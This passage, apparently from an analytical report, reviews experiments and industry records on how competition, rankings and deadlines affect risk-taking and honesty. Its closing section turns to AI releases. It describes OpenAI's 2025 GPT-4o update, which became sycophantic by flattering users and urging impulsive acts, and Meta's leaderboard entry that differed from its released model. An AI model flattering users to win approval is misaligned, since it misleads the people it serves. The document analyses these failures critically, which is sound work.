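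Companies can make this worse by matching the punishment to the size of the damage. Holmström describes a householder who can take precautions against burglary but cannot affect how much a burglar steals. The best insurance policy charges the householder a fixed sum for any burglary and covers the rest, because the amount stolen is not evidence of whether the householder took precautions. Similarly, if a manager controls whether a test takes place but not how many people a failure affects, a punishment that grows with the damage mostly adds to her fear and gives her another reason to refuse a launch that would do more good than harm.

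## Controlled experiments on competition, targets and risk

Experimenters can randomly assign people to different rewards and compare how they behave. Company records seldom isolate the effect of rewards this well, because a firm that pays large prizes may also attract people who like to gamble. But experiments are less realistic. None of those described here took place at an AI developer, and most participants were students or online volunteers playing for small sums.

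### A race between two imaginary companies

Fernández Domingos and Han ran the experiment closest to AI development. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and paired them. Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

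Unsafe development also paid more in each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. These payments were small compared with the prize of 100 units, worth £2, for the player who was further ahead at the end. Players who tied shared the prize.

Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer this setback. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 90% group who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds would therefore have a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

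These rules give players a strong incentive to play Unsafe occasionally. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them switches to Unsafe for one of those rounds, that player wins outright and earns 110.4 units. Even in the 90% group, the player has only a 10% chance of losing that money, so the average payoff is about 99 units.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test on the rules. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, whose average age was 28.5.

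Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data, which prevents researchers from choosing hypotheses after seeing the results. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% of the time in the 90% group. A winner who played like the average member of the 90% group had about an even chance of losing everything.

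The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The gap of about 8 percentage points between this group and each of the others is barely significant at the 5% level. It may partly reflect who took part, since 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The gap is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

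Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions failed, so they carried out an exploratory analysis, which produced the paper's best-known findings. In one regression, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high when their rival had just chosen Unsafe as when the rival had chosen Safe. The link was weaker and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in the type of regression they had registered, which allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play throughout.

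The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence that this makes players more likely to choose Unsafe is weaker still. Four of the main regressions include a player's position in the race. Players who were further ahead were significantly less likely to choose Unsafe in only one of them (p = 0.048), and that estimate applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. In the same regression, players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival appeared slightly more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead. In the two regressions that estimate a single effect of position for all situations, players further ahead also appeared slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was not significant.

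Players who were behind also had a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. A setback could happen only to a player who won or tied, so someone too far behind to catch up could collect the higher payment in every round at no risk. An AI developer that is behind does not have this protection, because a dangerous model can do harm whatever its leaderboard rank.

To interpret the results, the researchers simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When success strongly influenced which strategies spread, always choosing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%, starting with Unsafe and then copying the rival's last move did best at 60%, and starting with Safe and then copying did best at 90%. When the spread was more random, the simulation roughly matched how often real players chose Unsafe in each group. This supports the explanation only modestly, because the researchers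 chose the strategies after seeing how people had played and adjusted the simulation to fit.

The experiment cannot show whether competition causes unsafe development, because every participant had a rival and a prize to win, and only the maximum risk differed between groups. The risk also fell on the player who took it, whereas much of the concern about AI is about harm to others. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limitations. They also warn that the link between a player's choice and the rival's previous choice may not be causal, since both depend on what happened earlier in the race.

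### Paying only the winner

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, varied the competition in an experiment with 280 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway. In each of nine rounds, students received 100 units of experimental money and chose how much to bet. A bet had a two-in-three chance of losing and a one-in-three chance of winning 2.5 times the stake, so the average gain was about 17 units per 100 bet.

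Of these students, 160 kept whatever they earned. The other 120 competed in groups of three, and the student with the most money after nine rounds won 600 kroner (about $108). The other two received only the 50 kroner that all competitors got for taking part. Students expected to earn about the same on average under both schemes.

The researchers also varied how often students made decisions. Half the students in each scheme placed a new bet every round and saw the result immediately. The other half chose one bet for three rounds at a time and saw the results only after the third. Competitors saw their opponents' results at the same intervals. The table shows the average bet out of 100.

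| Reward | New bet and results every round | New bet and results every three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| Prize for first of three | 59.9 | 54.7 |

When results came every round, students competing for the prize bet about 11 units more than those who kept their own earnings. When results came every three rounds, the competing students bet about 4 units less. The difference between these two effects is significant at the 5% level in a regression that accounts for gender and repeated bets by the same student.

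The evidence that competition raised bets is weaker than the evidence that the two effects differ. Eriksen and Kvaløy report a very small p-value for the increase of 11 units, but their test treats a student's nine bets as if nine different people had made them. In the first round, before anyone had seen a result, the increase was not significant (p = 0.20).

Competitors may be reluctant to commit to a risky bet for three rounds because they hate to fall far behind. The researchers suggest this explanation but did not test it directly. If frequent comparison does encourage risk, the finding could apply to AI developers. They are more like the groups that saw results every round, because leaderboards change whenever a company releases a model and teams can check their own benchmark scores between releases.

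Bets also differed by a student's position in the contest. When results came every round, students who were behind bet an average of 68.2 units and leaders bet 47.2. When results came every three rounds, students who were behind bet less than leaders in the middle three rounds (45.1 against 61.9), though this difference was not significant, and more in the final three (77.2 against 54.8). The increase at the end fits the theory that people gamble when an ordinary result will not win. But students were not randomly assigned to lead or trail. Leaders had usually won earlier bets, and winning money can change how people gamble even without a contest.

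A strategy's risk to a leader also depends on whether it tends to succeed or fail for everyone at once. Suppose a team leads a rival by 2 benchmark points, and the rival switches to a new training method whose results have the same average as the old method's but a standard deviation of 4 points. If the leader keeps the old method and scores exactly as expected, it wins 69% of the time. If it also adopts the new method, and the two teams' results are unrelated, its chance of winning falls to 64%. But if the new method always helps or hurts both teams equally, the leader can guarantee a win by copying its rival, because its 2-point lead doesn't change.

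Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, tested a theory of this kind with pairs of players who chose between a safe and a risky strategy. They varied how correlated the risky outcomes were and found that players mostly behaved as the theory predicted. By the same logic, an AI company that is ahead could copy a rival's risky launch even if it would avoid that risk when acting alone.

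In *On the Choice of Risk and Effort in Tournaments* (Nieken, 2010), each player in a two-person contest chose how much luck would affect the result, then how hard to work. In theory, both players should choose more luck so that they can work less. Players did work less when luck mattered more, but they did not learn to choose more luck. A reward scheme that should in theory encourage gambling may therefore have less effect on staff who do not work out its consequences.

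### Rank without a prize

Leaderboards give staff at AI developers a public ranking even when the ranking does not affect their pay. In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) tested whether a ranking alone can change behaviour. Their main experiment involved 252 finance professionals who regularly made investment decisions, and they ran a lower-stakes version with 432 students.

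Their January 2016 draft gives detailed results for 204 of the professionals and all of the students. Each professional began with €90 and made eight decisions about how much to put into a risky asset. The asset returned an average of 3.6% per period, compared with 1.5% for a safe alternative, but its value varied widely. Participants could borrow to invest up to twice what they had.

Some participants saw only their own results. Others also saw an anonymous ranking of themselves and five others after each period, but their rank did not affect their pay. In a third version, the bottom three received nothing from the game and the top three divided the group's combined wealth, with half going to the winner. The table below gives the draft's results, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from its standard errors. The estimated effects are adjusted for earlier investment returns.

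| | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average share invested without a ranking | 87.8% | 74.0% |
| Effect of a ranking alone, in percentage points | +19.1 (0.3 to 37.9) | +5.9 (−6.0 to 17.8) |
| Effect of a ranking with prizes, in percentage points | +23.7 (4.4 to 43.1) | +33.1 (21.2 to 45.0) |

A ranking alone made professionals take more risk, and adding prizes made little further difference. Students showed a clear response only when the ranking came with prizes. However, the draft's figures do not establish that a ranking has a larger average effect on professionals than on students, because both estimates are imprecise and their ranges overlap widely.

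The evidence about professionals who were losing is stronger. Professionals who saw the ranking invested about 5.7 percentage points more for each place lower in the table. Those in first place invested about 95% of their money, while those in the bottom three invested between 116% and 120%. The researchers also calculated ranks for professionals who never saw a table, and found no significant relationship between rank and risk. This suggests that losing professionals were reacting to the ranking itself and not only to having lost money.

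In the published article, Kirchler and colleagues again found that a ranking without prizes made professionals who were behind take more risk. They repeated the test in other experiments, for a total of 657 professionals. The effect was similar for men and women, and it remained when the researchers described the decision as an abstract lottery instead of an investment, and when the family's return was at stake instead of the professional's own.

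Professionals may respond to rank because they care more about winning. In the draft, they rated the importance of being the best at what they do at 5.57 out of 7, while students rated it at 4.84. Among professionals, but not students, each additional point was associated with investing about 11 percentage points more in the risky asset. Kirchler and colleagues could not tell whether finance attracts competitive people or makes people competitive. AI developers also employ people whose jobs involve public rankings, so their staff may react more like the professionals than the students, but nobody has run this experiment with them.

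Publicity may matter more to people who do not already care about rank. *Social Motives and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2021) studied 864 students and 330 finance professionals. Publicly naming winners or losers affected the students' risk-taking but had little effect on the professionals'.

Another experiment casts doubt on whether rank itself causes the difference. Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2024) gave people different amounts of money according to their rank. People in last place took 17.55 percentage points more risk than those in first when rank depended on effort or skill, and 11.34 points more when it depended on luck. When the researchers separated rank from money, they found that differences in risk-taking came mainly from how much money people had. A struggling team at an AI developer may likewise take risks because it is short of chips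 or bonus money, regardless of how its members feel about their rank. If so, hiding the leaderboard would do little to make the team more careful.

In both the Norwegian betting game and the investment game, the risky choice paid more on average. These experiments therefore show that competition can change how much people gamble, but not that the extra gambles were bad decisions.

Competition can affect the kind of risk people take as well as the amount. Kirchler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler, in which students chose between assets with similar average returns and similar overall variation. Students who were behind mostly chose assets with a small chance of a large gain, while those who were ahead mostly chose assets that usually returned a little more than average but occasionally returned far less.

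Skipping a safety test resembles the leaders' choice because it usually saves time but carries a small chance of very large harm, known as tail risk. A leading AI developer might therefore avoid an experimental training method that could make it lose first place, yet skip a test that would probably find nothing.

### Missed goals and dishonesty

A fixed target can affect people's honesty as well as their appetite for risk. In a laboratory experiment, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, found that people who missed a specific goal were more likely to behave unethically than people who had been told to do their best, for example by reporting work they had not done. This happened whether or not people were paid for reaching the goal, and it was especially common among those who had only just missed it.

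Suppose a team must complete 100 safety checks before a launch and has finished 97 by the evening before. The team could report all 100 as complete, and its members may tell themselves that three checks hardly matter. A team that has finished only 40 would need to tell a much larger lie, which its manager would be more likely to notice. If the laboratory result applies at AI developers, auditors should look especially closely at teams that report narrowly reaching a target.

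The finding also suggests that removing a bonus would not remove all the pressure to cheat, because an engineer may still want to avoid telling colleagues that she missed the deadline. A company that stops paying bonuses for on-time launches but keeps announcing launch dates could therefore still tempt staff to hide unfinished work.

Rankings may have a similar effect. Kirchler and colleagues cite an experiment by Charness, Masclet and Villeval in which telling people their rank encouraged unethical behaviour. They also cite several studies in which rankings made people work harder and perform better. An employer that removed a ranking to prevent cheating might lose some of that effort.

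The same trade-off is central to a wider debate about goals. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues argue that other researchers have exaggerated the benefits of setting goals, but they accept that hundreds of studies in many countries have found that specific, challenging goals can improve performance. A deadline could help an AI team finish both its model and its safety tests sooner. The experiment on dishonesty is a reason for someone outside the team to check whether the work is complete, rather than a reason to abandon deadlines altogether.

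### From a short game to a launch decision

The most consistent result across these experiments is that people take more risk when they are behind and the rewards go to those at the top. Students in Norway did so when they saw results every round, and both students and finance professionals did so in the investment game. The race experiment supports this only weakly. It is less clear whether competition makes people take more risk on average, because its effect depended on how often participants saw results and, when there was no prize, on who took part.

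Stakes at AI developers are far larger than in any of these games. The prize in the race was £2. The professionals in the investment game averaged €54 for 45 minutes, about 2.8 times their usual hourly pay after tax, and the luckiest received €600. An engineer with millions of dollars in stock has much more to gain from a successful launch, but also more to lose, and people who gamble freely with €90 may be careful with their savings and careers. Kirchler and colleagues acknowledge that larger prizes might have had a different effect.

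Participants also could hardly hurt anyone else by being reckless. The closest case was the version of the investment game in which the family's return was at stake, but family members are not strangers. Some people who gamble with their own money would refuse to endanger a hospital's patients, while others might take more risk when someone else bears the loss. These experiments cannot show which reaction would be more common at an AI developer.

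Participants in the games were also told how likely a loss was, or at least how much an investment's returns had varied in the past. Staff preparing a new model often have no such figure. They have to decide whether to spend time looking for a danger that may not exist, and a bonus or a rival's launch could affect how hard they look. Participants in these games could not investigate a risk before accepting it, so the results provide little evidence about whether competition makes staff cut back on safety testing.

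Participants in the race and investment games also made their decisions alone, in less than an hour, and no one could overrule them. At an AI developer, an engineer who wants to launch may need approval from a manager or a separate safety team. They could stop a reckless launch, but if their own rewards depend on the same launch date, they may be just as eager to go ahead.

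## Records from other industries with rankings and deadlines

Fund managers, athletes and drug regulators have much more at stake than the players in those experiments, and records of their decisions go back decades. But their ranks and deadlines were not assigned at random, so the reliability of each study depends on how well it rules out other differences. A fund that falls behind may differ from the leader in many ways besides rank, and a drug approved just before a deadline may have been hard to assess from the start.

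### Fund managers who trail at mid-year

A mutual fund invests a pool of savers' money, and the company that runs it usually charges a percentage of the pool. Savers pour new money into the funds with the best recent results, so a top rank at the end of the year brings in far more fees than a middle rank. Finishing last costs a fund little more than finishing in the middle. A fund that is behind in June therefore has the same reason to gamble as a trailing team in tournament theory.

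Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, looked for such gambling in the returns of 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. They compared each fund's volatility (how widely its returns vary) in the early and later parts of each year. Funds that were losing at mid-year raised their volatility more than funds that were winning.

Comparing changes in volatility rules out some other explanations, such as a fund that always takes large risks or a volatile autumn on the stock market, which affects winning and losing funds alike. But a losing fund can become riskier even if its manager changes nothing, because shares that have fallen sharply tend to become more volatile, and losing funds probably hold more of them.

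Volatility is also hard to estimate from monthly returns. Half a year contains only six, and an estimate based on so few is typically wrong by about 30%. With around 125 daily returns, the typical error is about 6%. *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) repeated the test with daily returns, and the difference between losers and winners disappeared. Busse attributed the earlier result to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to resemble the next day's.

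Suppose a fund's daily returns vary by the same amount all year but become autocorrelated in the second half, when each day's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous day's. Gains and losses then come in short runs, which add up over a month. With 21 trading days in a month, the standard deviation of monthly returns rises by about 18%. Someone with only monthly data could mistake this for the manager taking more risk.

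The debate continued after Busse. Jans and Otten (2005), in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*, cite a finding by Goriaev, Nijman and Werker that autocorrelation distorts the monthly tests less than the daily ones. They also cite Taylor, who argues that leading managers may take more risk than trailing ones. After three decades of research, it is still uncertain whether trailing fund managers take extra risk.

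Even a clear result would describe a fund's incentives better than its manager's. *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Ma, Tang and Wang, 2024), a survey of this research, distinguishes between the rewards for attracting savers' money, managers' concern for their careers, and the terms of their contracts. A manager who expects to lose their job after finishing last has a reason for caution that the fund's fee income does not reflect. Outsiders have the same difficulty with AI developers because they can see leaderboard ranks but not staff reviews.

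### Weightlifters who can see the scoreboard

In weightlifting, researchers can see how much risk a competitor chose separately from the result, because lifters must announce the weight of each attempt in advance. Each lifter has six attempts, three at each of two lifts, and only the heaviest success at each lift counts. A heavier bar offers a better score but a greater chance that the attempt adds nothing. Everyone can see the ranking after each round.

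*Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses records of 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Stronger lifters both rank higher and attempt heavier weights, so a simple comparison of leaders with the rest would mostly measure strength. The paper's strictest comparison therefore follows the same lifter through a single competition. This is possible because ranks change enough during a competition, with a lifter's best and worst positions differing by 6.4 places on average.

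Weightlifters announced heavier attempts as they dropped from first place to sixth, then lighter ones as they fell further, and below seventeenth they announced about the same weight as in first. This fits the theory that people gamble when a gamble could win them something, since a lifter in twentieth place has almost no chance of a medal at any weight.

The estimated size of the effect depends on the method. Comparing the same athlete at different ranks gives a difference of about 0.9 kg between first and sixth. Methods that also correct for how earlier attempts affect rank give at least 1.8 kg, which is half the usual increase from one round to the next.

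Two details make prizes a more likely explanation for the pattern. The largest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second, where a gold medal is at stake, and between third and fourth, where any medal is at stake. Athletes also attempted about 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival ahead was close and the rival behind was far away, and about 1.2 kg less when the reverse was true. A general dislike of losing would not obviously produce either result.

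At any given weight, athletes were at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when they were ranked sixth than when they were first. Genakos and Pagliero think pressure is the most likely reason, because athletes also failed more often in close contests and at more prestigious events. Tiredness explained very little. This result appears only after they control closely for ability, whereas the result for announced weights holds under every method they tried.

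Counting failures can be a misleading way to judge recklessness. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so the additional 1.8 kg a lifter attempts in sixth place lowers it by about 2 points. The lifter still succeeds about 8 points more often in sixth place than in first. Someone who saw only the failed lifts would conclude that leaders take the most risk, even though they take less. A count of safety incidents at AI companies could mislead in the same way, because it depends on skill, pressure and luck as well as on how much risk each company accepted.

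Coaches usually choose the weight an athlete attempts, so the study may describe how coaches respond to rank more than how athletes do. AI developers can divide work in a similar way, with an executive picking a launch date that engineers have to meet.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *The ‘choke factor’* (2017) compares these contests with money management and drug development, where rewards also go mainly to those at the top. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* finds no support for the prediction that those who are behind take more risk, even though it studies professional sports teams in a contest with clear rewards and an uneven start.

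### Drug reviewers and their deadlines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Since a 1992 law, it has had target review times of about ten months for an ordinary application and six for a priority one. The agency judges its reviewers partly by the share of applications they finish on time. These targets are like release deadlines, but they apply to the people who approve a product rather than those who make it.

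According to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020), a 2008 study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drug approvals bunched just before their deadlines and that drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems once on sale. Carpenter and other colleagues reported the same pattern in 2012.

Haste is one possible explanation, and the difficulty of assessing the drug is another. Suppose reviewers need seven months for a simple drug and the full ten for a complicated one. The complicated drug will win approval close to its deadline, and it may also do more harm later, even if reviewers were equally careful with both. To isolate the effect of haste, a study would have to compare drugs that were equally hard to assess, and difficulty is hard to observe from outside the agency.

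The FDA disputed the finding. Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple replied in the same journal later in 2008, and Cohen and colleagues cite their reply as evidence that the original result may not be robust. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), which Cohen and colleagues also cite, used the FDA's own records. It found that serious problems were more common among drugs that had a priority review or already carried a boxed warning, the strongest kind of warning on an American drug label. Other easily quantified facts about the review generally did not predict problems. Schick and colleagues conclude that reviewers may be unable to foresee these problems from the data they receive, in which case more time would not help.

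That conclusion deserves some caution, because Nardinelli and Lanthier worked on both the reply and the later study, and the agency's own decisions were in question. Other evidence supports Carpenter and his colleagues. Patient Care Online reports that 71 of the 222 new medicines the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 later had a safety event, and that events were more frequent among those approved near a deadline. Three of the 123 events were withdrawals from the market and the rest were boxed warnings and safety announcements, so the association mostly concerns dangers that doctors learned about late rather than drugs that should never have been on sale.

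### The December surge

Cohen and colleagues avoided part of the difficulty by studying dates unrelated to when a company filed its application. They collected more than 8,000 drug approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, most of them going back to 1980. December accounted for 18.6% of approvals, compared with the roughly 8% expected if regulators spread them evenly. Approvals also rose in the last days of each month.

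Holidays provide the most persuasive evidence that reviewers were trying to finish pending work before a break. In the week before Thanksgiving, drug approvals rose in America but not elsewhere. In the week before Lunar New Year, they rose in China, Japan and South Korea but not in America or Europe. It is hard to see why complicated drugs would be ready for approval just before the local reviewers' holidays.

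The researchers then counted the adverse-effect reports that doctors, patients and manufacturers send to regulators when they suspect a drug has harmed someone. They compared drugs approved in the same year for the same disease. The table gives the percentage increase in reports, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Time of approval | United States | European Union |
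|---|---|---|
| December | 23% (0 to 51) | 18% (6 to 32) |
| Last days of a month | 24% (8 to 42) | 8% (0 to 17) |

All four estimates are in the same direction, although two narrowly miss significance at the 5% level. In years when December accounted for an unusually large share of approvals, the drugs approved that month had even more reports. American drugs approved just before Thanksgiving also had more reports than others. No comparable data exist for Asia, so the researchers could not check whether drugs approved before Lunar New Year caused more harm there.

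Popular drugs get more reports because more people take them. Cohen and colleagues therefore adjusted the American figures for the size of each drug's market, and the increases remained. They also found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than others and had not spent longer under review, which makes it less likely that regulators had saved their hardest cases for the end of the year.

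Another possibility was that companies with dangerous drugs timed their applications to catch reviewers in a December rush. To test this, the researchers used filing dates, which they could find for just over half of the drugs, to work out when the American reviews were due. Drugs with reviews due in December had no more adverse reports than the rest.

This counts against strategic filing, but it also fits poorly with the main explanation. Drugs due in December should be more likely to win approval that month, so a December rush should lead to more adverse reports for them too. The test may have been too imprecise to detect the increase, or many reviews may not have ended in the month they were due. Still, the evidence that regulators hurry before holidays is stronger than the evidence that hurrying harms patients.

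No reviewer appears to have earned anything from the surge. None of the regulators had a formal quota of approvals, and the FDA's financial year ends in September, so a quota there would have produced a surge in September. Participants in Schweitzer and colleagues' laboratory study also responded to goals that carried no payment.

Reviewers in a hurry could reject drugs as easily as approve them, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that approvals are more attractive because people can count them. The FDA mentions the number of new drugs when it asks Congress for money. Companies and patients complain immediately about a rejection, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear, and nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevented. Managers at an AI developer face the same imbalance, since they can announce a launch but cannot point to an accident that a delay prevented.

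Cohen and colleagues also roughly estimated how many deaths the rush causes. About 77 drugs win approval each December in America and Europe, and a drug approved in another month has about 1,200 adverse reports on average. A 20% increase for those 77 drugs would mean about 18,500 extra reports. If 7.6% of them involve a death, as in the American data, the rush causes about 1,400 deaths a year, and other assumptions give totals of up to 9,000. These figures include every reported death, though a report records only a suspicion that the drug caused it. They also leave out the benefit to patients who got a drug sooner, and the researchers accept that hurried approval could improve public health if regulators are normally too cautious.

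They propose two remedies that would not slow the whole year's work. A regulator could limit each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous eleven months. Or it could place drugs approved just before a holiday in a "holding-tank" and check them again in early January. An AI developer could adopt the second idea by having staff recheck any model they approved in the final days before a launch date, once that date has passed.

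### Bad judgement and fraud under volume targets

Some employers reward staff for how much work they complete, regardless of their rank or when they finish. Cohen and colleagues note that other researchers have found surges like December's in software sales, patent approvals, court decisions and spending by American government agencies. A surge alone does not show whether people worked harder, lowered their standards or falsified something.

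A loan officer who earns $500 for each loan she approves might review an applicant with a 10% chance of default. The bank would make $3,000 if he repaid and lose $50,000 if he defaulted, so it should expect to lose $2,300. If the bank leaves the decision to her and she approves the loan, she has made a bad judgement that her pay encouraged, but every figure in the file may be correct. If she overstates the applicant's income on the form so that he qualifies, she has committed fraud.

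Employers need different checks for these two cases. An auditor who compares the form with the applicant's payslips will catch the false income, but will find nothing wrong with the honest file. The bank will discover the officer's bad judgement only when many of her loans fail, and even then it may struggle to tell whether her lower standards or a recession caused the failures.

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, set demanding sales goals for its branch staff, and some of them opened accounts that customers had not asked for. American regulators penalised the bank in 2016. The case confirms that people outside the laboratory can respond to a target by faking the result. We cannot tell from this case how many of those staff would have been honest under a lower target, because the bank did not assign its goals at random.

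At an AI developer, reporting a safety test that never took place would resemble the fake accounts at Wells Fargo, while launching a model after an honest report of a 2% risk would resemble the bad loan. The Wells Fargo case is a reason to verify that tests happened, but it offers little evidence on whether staff would accept too much risk after reading accurate results. Excessive risk-taking of that kind seems harder for a board to detect than faked tests.

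### Which job is most like launching an AI model

These jobs differ from AI development in ways that affect how much people gamble and how quickly they learn from mistakes.

| Work | When results appear | Who bears a failure | Can others trace it to one person? | Does an outside body approve the work first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing a fund | Daily | Mostly savers | Often | Not individual trades |
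| Lifting weights | Within seconds | The athlete and team | Yes, though a coach may have chosen the weight | No |
| Approving a drug | Over months or years | Mostly patients | Seldom | The regulator is the outside body |
| Approving a loan | Over months or years | The bank and sometimes the borrower | Usually | Usually not |
| Launching an AI model | Quickly for scores, perhaps years later for harm | Users, outsiders and the company | Seldom | Usually not |

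Drug approval is the closest match for the decision to launch an AI model. In both cases, specialists must judge a complicated product from incomplete tests, other people bear most of the harm, and the date is easier to see than the quality of the review. If the December results are right, a safety team may become less careful near a deadline even when its members have no financial stake in the product.

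The comparison is much weaker for the engineers who build the model. Drug reviewers do not work for the company that wants to sell the drug, and they do not compete with another regulator for first place. They also receive far more evidence, from human trials that typically last five to ten years and applications that can exceed 100,000 pages. AI developers usually approve their own models, often after weeks of testing. The drug studies cannot show whether commercial pressure makes AI developers' decisions hastier or more careful than the FDA's.

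Weightlifting is the better guide to how a model team might respond to its leaderboard position, since both contests have visible rankings, close rivals and large rewards at the top. By this comparison, a team just behind the leader would take the largest gambles, and one far down the table would not gamble. But a lifter risks only their own result. The lifter's gamble is also public because the weight is announced, whereas an AI team's rivals and customers can see its score without knowing which safety tests it skipped to achieve it.

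Researchers could not simply repeat these studies with AI models. The American estimate for December is based on 7,189 drug-disease pairs and still falls just short of statistical significance. With data that noisy, a study of 100 AI launches could reliably detect an increase in harm only if it were roughly sixfold or larger.

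## Releases at AI developers where measured progress and safety pulled apart

Even without a statistical study, individual launches can show what a company measured before deciding to release a model. Some models did well on their tests but were released with a serious fault. In other cases, a company gave up a launch date or stopped training because of a safety concern. No company statement or news report about these decisions connects them to an employee's rating, bonus or promotion, so any role for individual rewards is an inference.

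### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to launch it.

The fault began in training, which OpenAI does partly by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new score probably favoured agreement. This change and several others had each looked like an improvement, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting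 sycophancy.

OpenAI then put the model through its usual checks. The model did well on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding and conversation. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it, judging by measures such as their thumbs-up ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it.

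The only warning came from experienced staff, whom OpenAI asks to talk to each new model. Some said this one felt slightly off, and others worried about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no launch test measured it, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. This closely fits the multitask problem, because OpenAI cared about avoiding sycophancy but did not measure it.

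The A/B test was a weak check for flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to get them in a test too, whether it has become more helpful or more flattering.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a 31% chance of being faulty. Now suppose that in A/B tests, users prefer 90% of sound updates but only 30% of faulty ones. A good result cuts the chance of a fault to about 13%, which makes launching look much safer. But if the fault is flattery, users may prefer 90% of faulty updates too, and a good result would leave the chance of a fault at about 31%.

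OpenAI launched because of positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the testers. That is easier to judge with hindsight. In the example above, more than two in three of the testers' warnings would be false alarms, and OpenAI has not published how often its own testers' concerns turn out to be right.

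In its account, OpenAI does not name the people who made the decision or mention a deadline or rival. Anyone whose performance review depended on ChatGPT's popularity would have had a reason to trust the A/B test over the testers. But a company that trusts numbers more than impressions could have made the same choice even if every employee had a fixed salary.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of exposure could have affected many people.

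OpenAI also changed its launch criteria. It had tracked problems such as deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) mostly to follow its progress, and it promised to let them block a launch. It said it would do this based on testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy and let volunteers try models early. A sycophancy test covers the previous failure, but acting on testers' impressions could also catch faults that nobody has thought to measure. That promise is harder to enforce, because managers can always decide that an impression was too vague to justify a delay.

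### A leaderboard entry that differed from the product

A model's score can also come from a different version than the one customers receive. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking people to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That version was tuned for conversation and differed from the one Meta released for developers to download. Meta denied having trained its models on benchmark questions, but the ranking could still have been misleading because customers could not get the version that was ranked.

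Choosing which score to publish can mislead people even when every score is obtained honestly. Suppose a company privately enters ten equally good versions of a model, and luck in the voting gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 15 points too high, so a company that publishes only that score gains those points without improving the model. A rival that enters one version gets no such boost, so allowing private entries favors companies that can afford many of them.

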